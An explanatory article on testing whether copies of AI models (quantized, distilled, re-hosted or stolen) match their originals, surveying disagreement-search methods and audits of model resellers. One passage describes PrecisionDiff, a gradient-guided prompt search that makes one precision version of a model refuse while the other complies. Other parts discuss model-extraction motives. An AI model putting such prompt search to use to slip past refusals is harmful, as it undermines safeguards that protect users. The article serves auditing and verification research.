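# Can searching for disagreements show whether a copy of an AI model matches its original?

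## What does it mean for a copy to match its original?

A trained AI model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which output goes with which input. People copy models to run them on cheaper hardware, sell access to them, adapt them to a new job, or get them without paying. Someone may then need to know whether the copy still behaves like the original. The common check is to give both models the same test questions and compare their scores. Disagreement search is more targeted: an algorithm or a person constructs inputs intended to make the two models give different outputs. Its theory dates back to work on simple machines in the 1950s, and researchers now use versions of it to study model theft, verify neural networks mathematically, and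 audit language models.

Whether a copy passes depends on what its maker meant to preserve, and that differs from one kind of copy to the next.

### How copies arise

Compression is the most common way to make a copy. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Both methods deliberately change the model's function to save memory or time, but users are not supposed to notice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal of quantization as producing a "drop-in replacement" for the original model.

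Re-hosting comes with the same expectation. Some developers publish their models' weights, and other companies then run these open-weight models and sell access, so the same nominal model can reach customers through many providers with different infrastructure (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven served something measurably different from the weights Meta had released. A provider might have quantized the model, watermarked its text, fine-tuned it or got a setting wrong, and the test cannot identify the cause. A later audit, in *KBF* (2026), covered eleven platforms that resell access to models and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were sold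 as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive proprietary models in the survey. This pattern is consistent with platforms substituting cheaper models to save money, though the counts alone do not prove a motive.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, so the copy is meant to differ somewhat from the original. The developer may not know how far the difference spreads. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and then had it continue Wikipedia passages unrelated to code. Their test could still detect the change.

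A developer can also copy a model using only its outputs. In distillation, the developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to reproduce them. An outsider can do much the same without permission through a paid service, which is one form of model theft. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for this theft. Some thieves want the model's skill without paying to train it, so they need a copy that answers well but have no reason to want the original's errors. Others want to practice attacks, for example by finding images that fool the original, and need a copy that makes the same errors.

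### Four levels of match

These two thieves need different definitions of success, which Jagielski and colleagues rank from strictest to loosest. The strictest is an exact copy, with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and neurons) and the same weights. Functional equivalence is weaker. Two models f and g are functionally equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that nobody would ever send. Fidelity is the probability that f and g agree on an input drawn from a chosen probability distribution. For a classifier, agreement usually means the same top label. Equal task accuracy is the loosest standard, because it compares each model only with the right answers, not with the other model.

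Exact equality is too strict when outputs are long decimal numbers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) therefore call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of them. If ε and δ are both zero and the set includes every possible input, the two models are functionally equivalent, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero.

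Fidelity is defined only relative to a distribution of inputs. The obvious choice is natural data, the kind of inputs the model meets in use, which fill very little of the space of possible inputs. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and almost every way of filling in that list produces something like television static. Photographs of actual things lie in a thin region of that space, often pictured as a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. Jagielski and colleagues give this concentration as the reason fidelity is so much easier to reach than functional equivalence. A copy can match the original closely on the surface and differ from it elsewhere, and in their experiments agreement fell on random inputs.

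Accuracy is a poor stand-in for fidelity even on natural data. Take three photographs and two classifiers:

| Photograph | Right answer | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | fox | dog | fox |

Each model gets two of the three photographs right, so their accuracy is equal. They agree only on the second photograph, so fidelity is one third. More generally, two models with the same accuracy a, where a is at least one half, can disagree on up to 2(1 − a) of the questions. At 90% accuracy, they can disagree on as many as one question in five.

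A compressed copy of a model can get the same score as its original while answering many questions differently. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) compared a 27-billion-parameter model, which picks one option from a fixed list, with a 4-bit copy of it on 31,275 public questions. Both scored 83.7%, but the copy gave a different answer to 1,000 questions: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another, leaving the copy with six fewer correct answers overall.

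Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy moved by at most about two points while up to 13.6% of answers flipped, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. This seems odd, since random damage ought to spoil more answers than it repairs. They attribute it to the margin between a model's best and second-best option. Compression adds a little noise to the scores, which changes an answer only where the margin is small, and models tend to have small margins on the questions they already get wrong. Wrong answers therefore change much more often than right ones, about twice as often or more in most of their tests, and enough of them become correct to nearly offset the right answers that are lost.

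Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might be enough when the task closely resembles the benchmark. That seems right for a buyer who only wants good answers, but it is wrong for anyone who has tested the original for safety, or built software around how it behaves, and wants that work to carry over to the copy.

### Why outputs cannot fix the weights

Questioning a model cannot establish the top level of the scale, because different weights can produce the same function. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum, and multiplies the outcome by an outgoing weight. With the common rule ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one changes nothing. For example, 3 × max(0, 2x) equals 1.5 × max(0, 4x) for every x. Reordering the neurons in a layer also changes nothing,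 as long as their connections move with them, and a layer of h neurons has h! possible orderings. Jagielski and colleagues add that a network may contain dead neurons, which never contribute to the output.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalog these changes, which they define as transformations of the weights that leave the output the same on every input. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also allow them. Their attention step multiplies two weight matrices together (the query and key matrices), and the output depends on these matrices only through their product. One can therefore multiply the first by any invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the second without changing the model's output.

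So outputs can at best identify a family of networks that all compute the same function. This also means that two models may be functionally equivalent even if their weight files differ. Identical files do show that the models compute the same function, apart from effects of the software that runs them. When the files differ, Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding equivalence from the weights is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

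### What the tester can see

Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access also includes the weights and everything the model computes along the way. Jagielski and colleagues rank access to outputs from least to most detailed: only the chosen label (hard-label access), the label with its score, the scores of the top few candidates, the scores of all candidates, and the logits, which are the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts log-probabilities and a model's internal activations in a middle category, grey-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, instead treat access as one continuous scale that runs from the output back through the hidden layers.

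The level of match being tested matters for a disagreement search because a label changes only when a different candidate gets the highest score. Two models can return the same label on thousands of inputs while their logits differ on every one, and a tester with hard-label access would not see those differences.

Outsiders usually have limited access to a model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return log-probabilities, but only for the top 5 to 20 candidate tokens. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigators could not even query the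 main model involved.

A tester may have more access to one model than to the other. A customer checking a re-hosted Llama model can download the original's weights but sees only the copy's outputs. A customer who suspects that a closed model has changed since last month may have only saved answers from the original.

### When the output is a draw from a distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token at random. It first computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each token i in its vocabulary. It then picks token i with probability exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where a higher temperature T makes the choice vary more. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, so two different answers do not show that two models differ.

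Gao and colleagues therefore compare distributions. For a prompt x, the original defines a distribution P over possible completions and the copy defines a distribution Q. They test whether P = Q on a chosen set of prompts, so their test resembles fidelity. Chauvin and colleagues state a stricter standard, under which two services are equivalent only if their distributions match on all prompts. Under the formula above, every token has some chance, however small, so the original could produce any completion. Showing a difference therefore requires a prompt and enough repeated samples to tell P from Q.

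Setting the temperature to zero, so that each model always takes its most probable token, discards most of the information in the models' output probabilities. If the original answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the copy with probability 0.55, both return "yes" at temperature zero, but a user who samples will get another answer 10% of the time from the original and 45% of the time from the copy.

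Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". They differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Rounding makes the sum depend on that order. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

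Compressed copies also vary between runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a server running one 4-bit copy, with the same weights and settings, and up to 22 of 2,400 answers changed. The quantization itself had changed 136. Restarting the uncompressed model on a different serving program changed no answers. A tester who never compares a model with itself will count some of the server's noise as disagreement. If the tester can make both models use the same random seed, generation becomes nearly deterministic (*DiFR*, 2025), and comparing outputs directly makes sense again.

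### One witness, any number of agreements

If two models have repeatable outputs, a single input on which they differ proves that they are not functionally equivalent. Anyone with access to both models can check such an input, called a witness, by running each model on it once. Matching outputs on a million inputs do not prove equivalence, because the models may still differ on the next one.

Edward Moore proved a version of this in 1956 for finite-state machines, devices that step through a limited number of internal states as inputs arrive. Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that for any such machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would tell apart from the first. This is because the experimenter may have recorded everything the machine does, or only part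 of the behavior of a larger machine with states that the experiments never reached.

Neural networks can have hidden differences of the same kind. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks whose output is zero except on a vanishingly small fraction of the input space. Adding such a network's output to the original's produces a copy that differs from the original only on that fraction. Digital inputs are finite in number, so checking every one would show whether a copy matches. But for the 224-by-224 image, with 256 possible values for each number, the number of inputs to check has more than 360,000 digits.

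A certificate is evidence that guarantees agreement, either on all inputs or up to a stated error rate under a stated distribution. It always requires some knowledge beyond the list of matching outputs. For Moore's machines, that knowledge is the number of states. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* states that no algorithm can work out every machine of this general kind when that number is unknown. For a neural network, the knowledge might be the weights of both models, which can allow a mathematical proof, or the architecture, which Carlini and colleagues assume when they reconstruct a network from its answers. It might also be that the test inputs were randomly sampled from the distribution that matters, which supports a statistical bound. A search that finds no witness does not support that kind of bound, because it picks inputs for their power to expose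 differences and not at random.

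## How are inputs that make two models disagree generated?

Most disagreement searches for classifiers follow the same loop. A tester picks a starting input, usually a test image that both models label the same way, and defines an objective, a number that rises as the models get closer to giving different labels. An algorithm then changes the input to raise that number. With white-box access, it can compute the objective's gradient, which shows how much slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower the objective. With black-box access, it makes random changes, called mutations, and keeps those that raise the objective. After each change, the algorithm runs both models. If their labels differ, the input is a witness. Otherwise, the loop continues until the time or query budget runs out.

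Ordinary test data contain few inputs on which a good copy and its original disagree. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with a copy that had 8-bit weights and found 62 disagreements on 10,000 test images (*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*). Adversarial images, which attackers alter slightly so that a model mislabels them, also produce few disagreements, presumably because an image that fools the original tends to fool the copy too. In a test by Tian and colleagues, cited in *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images of handwritten digits produced a disagreement.

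### A wider gap is not a changed answer

Whether a search finds an input that makes two models disagree depends a lot on its objective. Suppose the original takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and answers yes if x1 + x2 is above 1. Compression has altered one weight, so the copy answers yes if x1 + 1.1·x2 is above 1. The gap between their scores is 0.1·x2. An algorithm that maximizes this gap keeps increasing x2 without limit, even though both models answer yes. At (0, 100), for example, the scores are 100 and 110.

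The labels differ only between the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 + 1.1·x2 = 1. For positive x2, this region is a thin wedge with its tip at (1, 0). It contains the point (0, 0.95), where the original scores 0.95 and outputs no, while the copy scores 1.045 and outputs yes. The two scores differ by only 0.095. If x1 and x2 must stay between 0 and 1, as pixel brightness does, the wedge covers about 4.5% of the possible inputs. The scores differ most along the edge x2 = 1, where both models output yes except at the corner (0, 1).

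A search that widens the gap may pass through the wedge where the models disagree, but it can also jump over it. For example, a search that starts at (0.5, 0.22) and raises x2 by 0.1 at a time goes from x2 = 0.42, where both models answer no, to x2 = 0.52, where both answer yes. Each later step then takes it further from the disagreement it missed.

A better objective is the smaller of the two margins, min(x1 + 1.1·x2 − 1, 1 − x1 − x2), which is positive only where the copy answers yes and the original answers no. At (0.5, 0.52) it equals −0.02 because the original also answers yes, and raising it moves the input back toward the wedge. The plain gap is still the right objective when the output is a number, such as a steering angle, and a disagreement means a difference above some tolerance.

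Researchers who study compressed language models measure the two quantities separately for the same reason. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) distinguishes divergence, the distance between two models' output probabilities, from flips, the answers that change. It cites Xu and colleagues, who defined a separate measure for each in 2021, and Nikolić and colleagues, who found that a common divergence measure tracks how much two models disagree but not in which direction.

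### Following gradients

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied differential testing, an older software technique, to neural networks. Programmers using this technique give the same input to several programs that should behave alike and treat any difference in the results as a possible bug. DeepXplore compares two or more networks trained for the same task, and it needs white-box access to all of them.

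Suppose every network puts a starting image x in class c. The algorithm picks one network, j, at random. It then looks for a changed image that j no longer puts in class c while the others still do, by maximizing

obj(x) = ( Σ_{i≠j} F_i(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] ) + λ2 · f_n(x)

Here F_i(x)[c] is the probability that network i assigns to class c. The part in brackets rises when the other networks become more confident in c or when j becomes less confident. With one original and one copy, it is the original's probability for c minus λ1 times the copy's, or the reverse. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron n that no earlier test input has activated. Pei and colleagues included it to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. They intended neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that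 a set of tests executes, but later researchers have questioned the value of neuron coverage. The weights λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the terms.

At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of this objective with respect to the image, holding the networks' weights fixed. It adjusts the gradient so that the changed image stays plausible, adds a small multiple of it to the image, and checks whether the networks' labels now differ. For photographs, Pei and colleagues allowed only changes that brighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches like dust on a lens. For Android apps, they let the algorithm add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components, but not delete any, so that the app would still work.

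DeepXplore tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: reading digits, recognizing objects in photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. The search found thousands of disagreements. On a laptop, the first one took about 0.2 seconds for digits, one second for photographs and eight seconds for Android apps. Neuron coverage was 34.4% higher than with random test images and 33.2% higher than with adversarial images, but the paper did not compare how many disagreements each method found. Raising λ2, the weight on the coverage term, from 0.5 to 3 made the first disagreement take longer to find on all five tasks, and almost three times as long for PDF files. Someone who only wants to know whether a copy differs might do better to leave the term out.

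The three networks for each task had somewhat different designs, so the experiment did not test near-identical copies. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes longer when two networks differ by only a neuron or two. This is because the two models' gradients nearly cancel. In the wedge example, each model's score changes quickly as the input moves, but the gap between the scores changes only a tenth as fast in x2 and not at all in x1. An algorithm that follows the gap therefore has only a small gradient to use.

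One experiment by Pei and colleagues comes close to comparing an original with an altered copy. They trained two networks of the same design to read digits, one on clean data and the other on data in which 30% of the 9s were labeled 1. DeepXplore then generated images that the clean network read as 9 and the other as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabeled examples. The disagreements could therefore be used to find the cause of the difference as well as to detect it.

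### Mutating and selecting

Gradients are often unavailable for compressed copies. Tian and colleagues point out that the gradient is undefined for a network with integer weights, and that software for running models on phones usually returns only the final output.

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box search for inputs on which a model and a close copy disagree. If the copy is close to its original, their decision boundaries (the borders between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another) nearly coincide, so any disagreement must lie close to a boundary, where a model's top two scores are almost equal. DiffChaser therefore looks for inputs that give one model nearly tied top scores, instead of measuring the difference between the models, and checks whether the other model assigns a different label.

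One method uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. The algorithm starts with 1,000 noisy variants of one image and computes the gap between the highest and second-highest logit for each. Variants with small gaps become parents. The algorithm mixes the pixels of two parents, changes some pixels at random, and repeats the process with the offspring until the two models label a variant differently. If the tester can see both models' logits, the algorithm uses half of the population to search for near-ties in the original and half to search for them in the copy. If the copy returns only labels, the algorithm can use the original's logits alone.

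Xie and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They made copies by truncating 1%, 50% or 100% of the weights to 16 bits, and allowed 120 seconds for each of 100 starting images. The baselines were DeepXplore and TensorFuzz, a black-box method that keeps an input for further mutation if it puts the network in a state not seen before. The table gives the share of starting images that led to a disagreement when 1% and 100% of the weights were truncated.

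| Original | Weights truncated | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |

With all weights truncated, DiffChaser needed about 12 seconds per image for LeNet-1 and 26 seconds for ResNet-20. DeepXplore's weak results fit the warning in its paper about similar networks, and neither baseline was built specifically to find such small differences.

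Xie and colleagues also converted the same classifiers to two formats for phones, TensorFlow Lite and Apple's CoreML, without quantizing them. Conversion alone should preserve a model's behavior, but DiffChaser found disagreements for 4% to 18% of starting images with TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% with CoreML. They suspect differences in implementation or in how the platforms handle decimal numbers. A boundary search can therefore mistake harmless differences for tampering, because it looks for inputs on which a model is nearly tied between labels, and rounding can change the label on those inputs. The tester should run each input that produces a disagreement several times on each model, and ideally also on a second honest installation of the original.

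Evidence from language models supports searching near decision boundaries. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a finding by Proskurina and colleagues that 4-bit quantization does the most damage on questions where the original model already had low confidence. This is consistent with Dutta and colleagues' attribution of changed answers to small margins.

However, an input close to a boundary may not make the models disagree. Near the tip of the wedge, at (1, 0), the two boundaries almost touch, so an input can be very close to both without lying between them. Tian and colleagues make this criticism of DiffChaser, whose objective ignores the difference between the models. They also object to the amount of computation it needs, because each new generation requires running both models on many images.

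Their alternative, DFLARE, makes one changed image at a time. It scores the image higher if the two models' outputs are further apart, or if the image produces a combination of outputs that has not come up earlier in the search. It also favors the kinds of change likely to raise the score. Tian and colleagues tested it on 21 pairs of models, each an original and a copy that they had pruned, quantized or distilled. DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, in 0.52 seconds and with 25 queries on average. DiffChaser needed more than 52 seconds and 3,642 queries, and its success rate dropped to around 20% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

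A success rate of 100% on all 21 pairs shows that none of the copies is functionally equivalent to its original, but it does not help a developer choose the best copy because every copy gets the same score. Tian and colleagues suggest that the search can still add information about how likely a copy is to deviate when several have nearly the same accuracy.

A search can be simpler still. Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, present DAEGEN, which uses hill climbing. It sets one random pixel to a random value, keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise undoes it. The score is

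|f1(x′) − f2(x′)| − c · ‖x′ − x‖

where f1 and f2 are the two models' outputs, x is the starting image and x′ the changed one. The second term penalizes images that have moved far from the start, and c sets the size of the penalty. DAEGEN needs the probability of the top label, so it does not work with hard-label access.

On three digit classifiers, DAEGEN succeeded from every starting image and took 0.4 seconds on average. Three versions of DeepXplore succeeded 62% to 83% of the time, and DLFuzz, another white-box method, succeeded 92% of the time. All four took more than five seconds. Random changes probably worked better than gradients partly because DeepXplore can only brighten or darken the whole picture or cover parts of it, while DAEGEN can change any pixel to any value.

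Matos Júnior and colleagues also compared DAEGEN with two black-box attacks, Simba and Tremba, which each target a single model. On pairs drawn from five photograph classifiers, DAEGEN produced a disagreement 99.2% of the time and needed about 950 queries. Simba succeeded 73.1% of the time with 559 queries, and Tremba 76.9% with 424. DAEGEN's lowest success rate was 97.7%, on VGG16 and VGG19, two versions of one design. Tremba's rate fell below 50% on that pair, so attacking one model seems to be a worse substitute for disagreement search when the two models are more alike.

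DFLARE and DAEGEN both reward a gap between the two models' outputs. Rewarding a gap can lead a search toward inputs where both models are confident of the same answer, but these two methods still succeed because they compare probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. When both models are almost certain of the same answer, both probabilities are close to 1 and the gap is close to 0, so the search gets little reward for such inputs. This reduces the problem but does not remove it.

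### Searching inside an image generator

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticizes black-box methods such as DiffChaser for needing many queries and for often producing unrealistic images, since only large changes to the pixels affect the label. DFLARE largely answers the first objection by using only 25 queries, but its random pixel changes can still make images look unrealistic.

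DiffGAN aims for realistic images by producing them with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic. The list of numbers is a point in the latent space, where nearby points tend to give similar images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues train a GAN on the test images for the task, including shifted, rotated and otherwise altered versions, then search its 100-dimensional latent space instead of the space of pixels. The same generator can be used for every pair of models that do the same task. Some methods for stealing models instead keep training the generator against a copy that is still learning.

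A genetic algorithm evolves these lists of numbers with two objectives. One is diversity, the distance between a new image and the disagreements already found. The other is divergence, the distance between the two models' probability vectors, plus 1 if their labels differ. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added this bonus because distance alone can rank an image with matching labels above one with different labels. For example, if one model gives four classes the probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, and the other gives them 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55, the vectors are about 0.35 apart, but both models choose the fourth class. If one model gives two classes the probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the models choose different labels, but the vectors are only about 0.03 apart. The distance is always less than 1 when both models choose the same class, so the bonus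 gives every image with different labels a higher divergence than any image with matching labels.

DiffGAN was tested on eight pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy, which were alternatives for the same job rather than originals and their compressed copies. On average, it found about four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, a baseline that mutates starting images, in the same amount of time. One pair consisted of two digit classifiers with the same design, trained on slightly different versions of the data. They disagreed on 95 of the 10,000 test images. In an hour, DRfuzz generated between 1,368 and 1,702 disagreements for this pair and DiffGAN generated between 4,161 and 4,531, although human judges could not recognize some of the images as digits.

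One input on which the models disagree is enough to show that a copy differs from its original, so the number of disagreements matters less to someone checking a copy than it may seem to. Thousands of images may also come from the same region where the models disagree. The diversity objective addresses this by favoring varied inputs. On one pair of object classifiers, a search for divergence alone produced 109,146 disagreements. The full method produced 80,700, but these were more varied.

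### Asking for confident conflict

The searches described so far stop as soon as the two models' labels differ, even if each model was nearly tied between labels. In *Controversial stimuli*, the neuroscientists Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) look for images on which two models confidently disagree, to find out which networks' judgments are most like people's. If model A confidently labels an image a 3 and model B confidently labels it a 7, a person's answer must contradict at least one of them.

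For models A and B and classes a and b, their score for an image x is

min{ p_A(a|x), 1 − p_A(b|x), p_B(b|x), 1 − p_B(a|x) }

where p_A(a|x) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains class a. The score is high only if all four numbers are high, which means that A finds a and not b while B finds b and not a. As in the wedge, taking the minimum prevents a large value in one place from making up for a failure elsewhere. The search starts from random noise, not from a real image, and follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75, and they restarted from new noise up to five times when a result fell below 0.85.

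They applied this to every pair among nine digit classifiers and seven classifiers of small color photographs. For some combinations of digits, the search never reached 0.75, and one successful image they show took 373 steps. They compared the synthesized images with natural test images, which often cause little or no disagreement between such models. For the digits, 30 people rated 720 of the synthesized images and 100 real ones. A classifier that models what each digit looks like predicted the ratings best overall, but ordinary classifiers did better on the real images alone. Images synthesized to make two ordinary classifiers disagree mostly looked meaningless to people.

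Searching only for inputs on which the two models confidently disagree is too strict for testing a good copy. Suppose none of the copy's probabilities differs from the original's by more than 0.1. A score of s requires the original to give class a a probability of at least s and the copy to give it at most 1 − s, so the two probabilities must differ by at least 2s − 1. The score therefore can't exceed 0.55. With a threshold of 0.75, the search would find nothing, even if the copy changed many labels near the decision boundary. A tester can use the same score with a threshold just above 0.5 to find changed labels, and treat a score of 0.75 or more as a sign of a larger change.

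Another method is to select existing images instead of synthesizing new ones. In *Let's disagree to agree*, Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024) ran 1,355 vision models on existing photographs and picked the 1,000 on which the models agreed least. This guarantees natural inputs, but it works less well for a close copy, since a dataset may contain few or no images on which the copy and the original disagree.

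### From pixels to text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, applied a joint objective to compressed language models. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, runs the same weights at two numerical precisions and searches for a prompt that makes the two versions behave in opposite ways. In their tests, this meant that one version refused a request and the other did not. The objective rewards prompts that draw one response from the first version and the opposite response from the second. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the algorithm uses gradients from both versions only to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs both versions on a sample of the candidates to see which comes closest to the goal.

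On four models with about 7 billion parameters each, PrecisionDiff's search succeeded for 84.0% of requests, after 63 rounds on average, when the two versions used different 16-bit floating-point formats. It succeeded for 99.5%, after 21 rounds on average, when one version used 16-bit integers and the other 8-bit integers. As with DiffChaser, coarser rounding made disagreements easier to find. PrecisionDiff succeeded 1.4 times as often on Vicuna-7B and 8.5 times as often on Llama-2-7B as the strongest baseline, a standard attack that optimizes the prompt against a single version. The joint objective therefore made a large difference for at least one model.

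All four models date from 2023, and the success rates may differ for current ones. The test uses only the first sentence of a response to classify it as a refusal or not, so it does not count differences that appear later. The search also needs gradients from both versions, which a developer has when checking its own compressed model but a customer of a hosted service does not.

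## What does a disagreement mean when the input is unlike real data?

Disagreement searches often produce inputs that look nothing like real data, so they can find disagreements that will never occur in use. If a search produces an image of static, for example, the developer of the copy may object that no user would ever send it. Restricting the search to realistic inputs meets this objection, but the search can then find only what its generator or filter allows, and it can miss disagreements that users will encounter.

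### Agreement falls away from the data

Two models can disagree on many unnatural inputs even if they differ only because of randomness in training. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing. They trained an original model, had it label a set of images, and trained copies on those labels. Most of the randomness in training is controlled by two seeds, one for the initial weights and one for the order of the images. They fixed both seeds, one of them, or neither, ran each version ten times, and measured how often the models agreed.

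The measurements used test images, uniform noise (every pixel gets a random brightness) and adversarial images. Each adversarial image was a test image with every pixel shifted by about a tenth of its range, in whichever direction raised the original model's error.

| Inputs | Both seeds fixed | Only image order fixed | Only initial weights fixed | Neither fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
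| Adversarial images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniform noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

With both seeds fixed, the only remaining randomness was small variation in how graphics chips carry out the calculations, yet the models still disagreed on about a third of the noise images. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that a thief who trained a copy on the original's exact training data still could not get much above 93.4% fidelity on test images.

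Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, found a similar drop in agreement on inputs much closer to real data. They sampled 2,500 blends of three training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They did this for 500 triplets and compared models trained with different seeds. Two runs of ResNet-18 agreed on 83.7% of the blends. Each run classified about 95.3% of the test photographs correctly, so two runs must agree on at least 90.6% of them. Across four model designs and three training methods, agreement on the blends ranged from 66.5% to 87.2%.

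In almost every pairing, the distilled copy was closer to its original on these blends than a network with the same design and starting weights that was trained on ordinary labels. So distillation passes on some of the original's behavior between the data points.

Noise is a stranger case. Somepalli and colleagues prove that a smooth enough network gives nearly the same output on almost all noise images. Let f(x) be the network's output, between 0 and 1, for an image x with n pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that changing x to y changes the output by at most (L/√n)·‖x − y‖, so that a smaller L means a smoother network. Then, for random pixels, f(x) is within t of its median with probability at least

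1 − L · exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

A 32-by-32 color image has n = 3,072. If L is 5, the output can go from 0 to 1 only when the pixels change by about a fifth of their range, and the formula guarantees that more than 99.98% of noise images give an output within 0.1 of the median. If L is 32, changing every pixel by about 3% can be enough to move the output from 0 to 1, and the formula guarantees nothing. Ordinary classifiers can be that sensitive to adversarial changes, so the theorem may not apply to them. But when Somepalli and colleagues plotted how real classifiers label images with shuffled pixels, they also saw large regions with a single label.

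If the Fashion-MNIST models behave this way, each assigns nearly all noise images to a single class. Two models would then agree on almost every noise image or on almost none, and an average agreement of 60% would mean that about 60% of the pairs use the same class. A thousand disagreements between two models on noise would therefore be little more evidence than one.

### Why training leaves this behavior open

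Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, the average error over the training examples. Two networks that give the same outputs on all of those examples therefore have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs. A network's behavior on other inputs depends on its design, its starting weights and the path that training happened to take.

A single pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's score is w·x + v·z, where z is the brightness of a corner pixel that is black (z = 0) in every training image. Training changes the weight v in proportion to z, so v never moves from its random starting value. One run may leave it at 0.3 and another at −0.4. The two networks can give identical scores to every picture of clothing, but their scores differ by 0.7 on a noise image with a white corner. (Many developers add a penalty that pulls unused weights toward zero, which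 would shrink this difference.)

However, leftover starting values can't be the main cause in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. If they were, fixing the initial weights should have raised agreement on noise, but agreement was 59.0% with the same initial weights and 60.2% with different ones. The weights that do move must also end up in different places. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, observed different predictions on unseen examples even in very simple models with a single nonlinearity. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) reports that as two runs start from ever more similar weights, the share of differing predictions levels off at about 2.9%.

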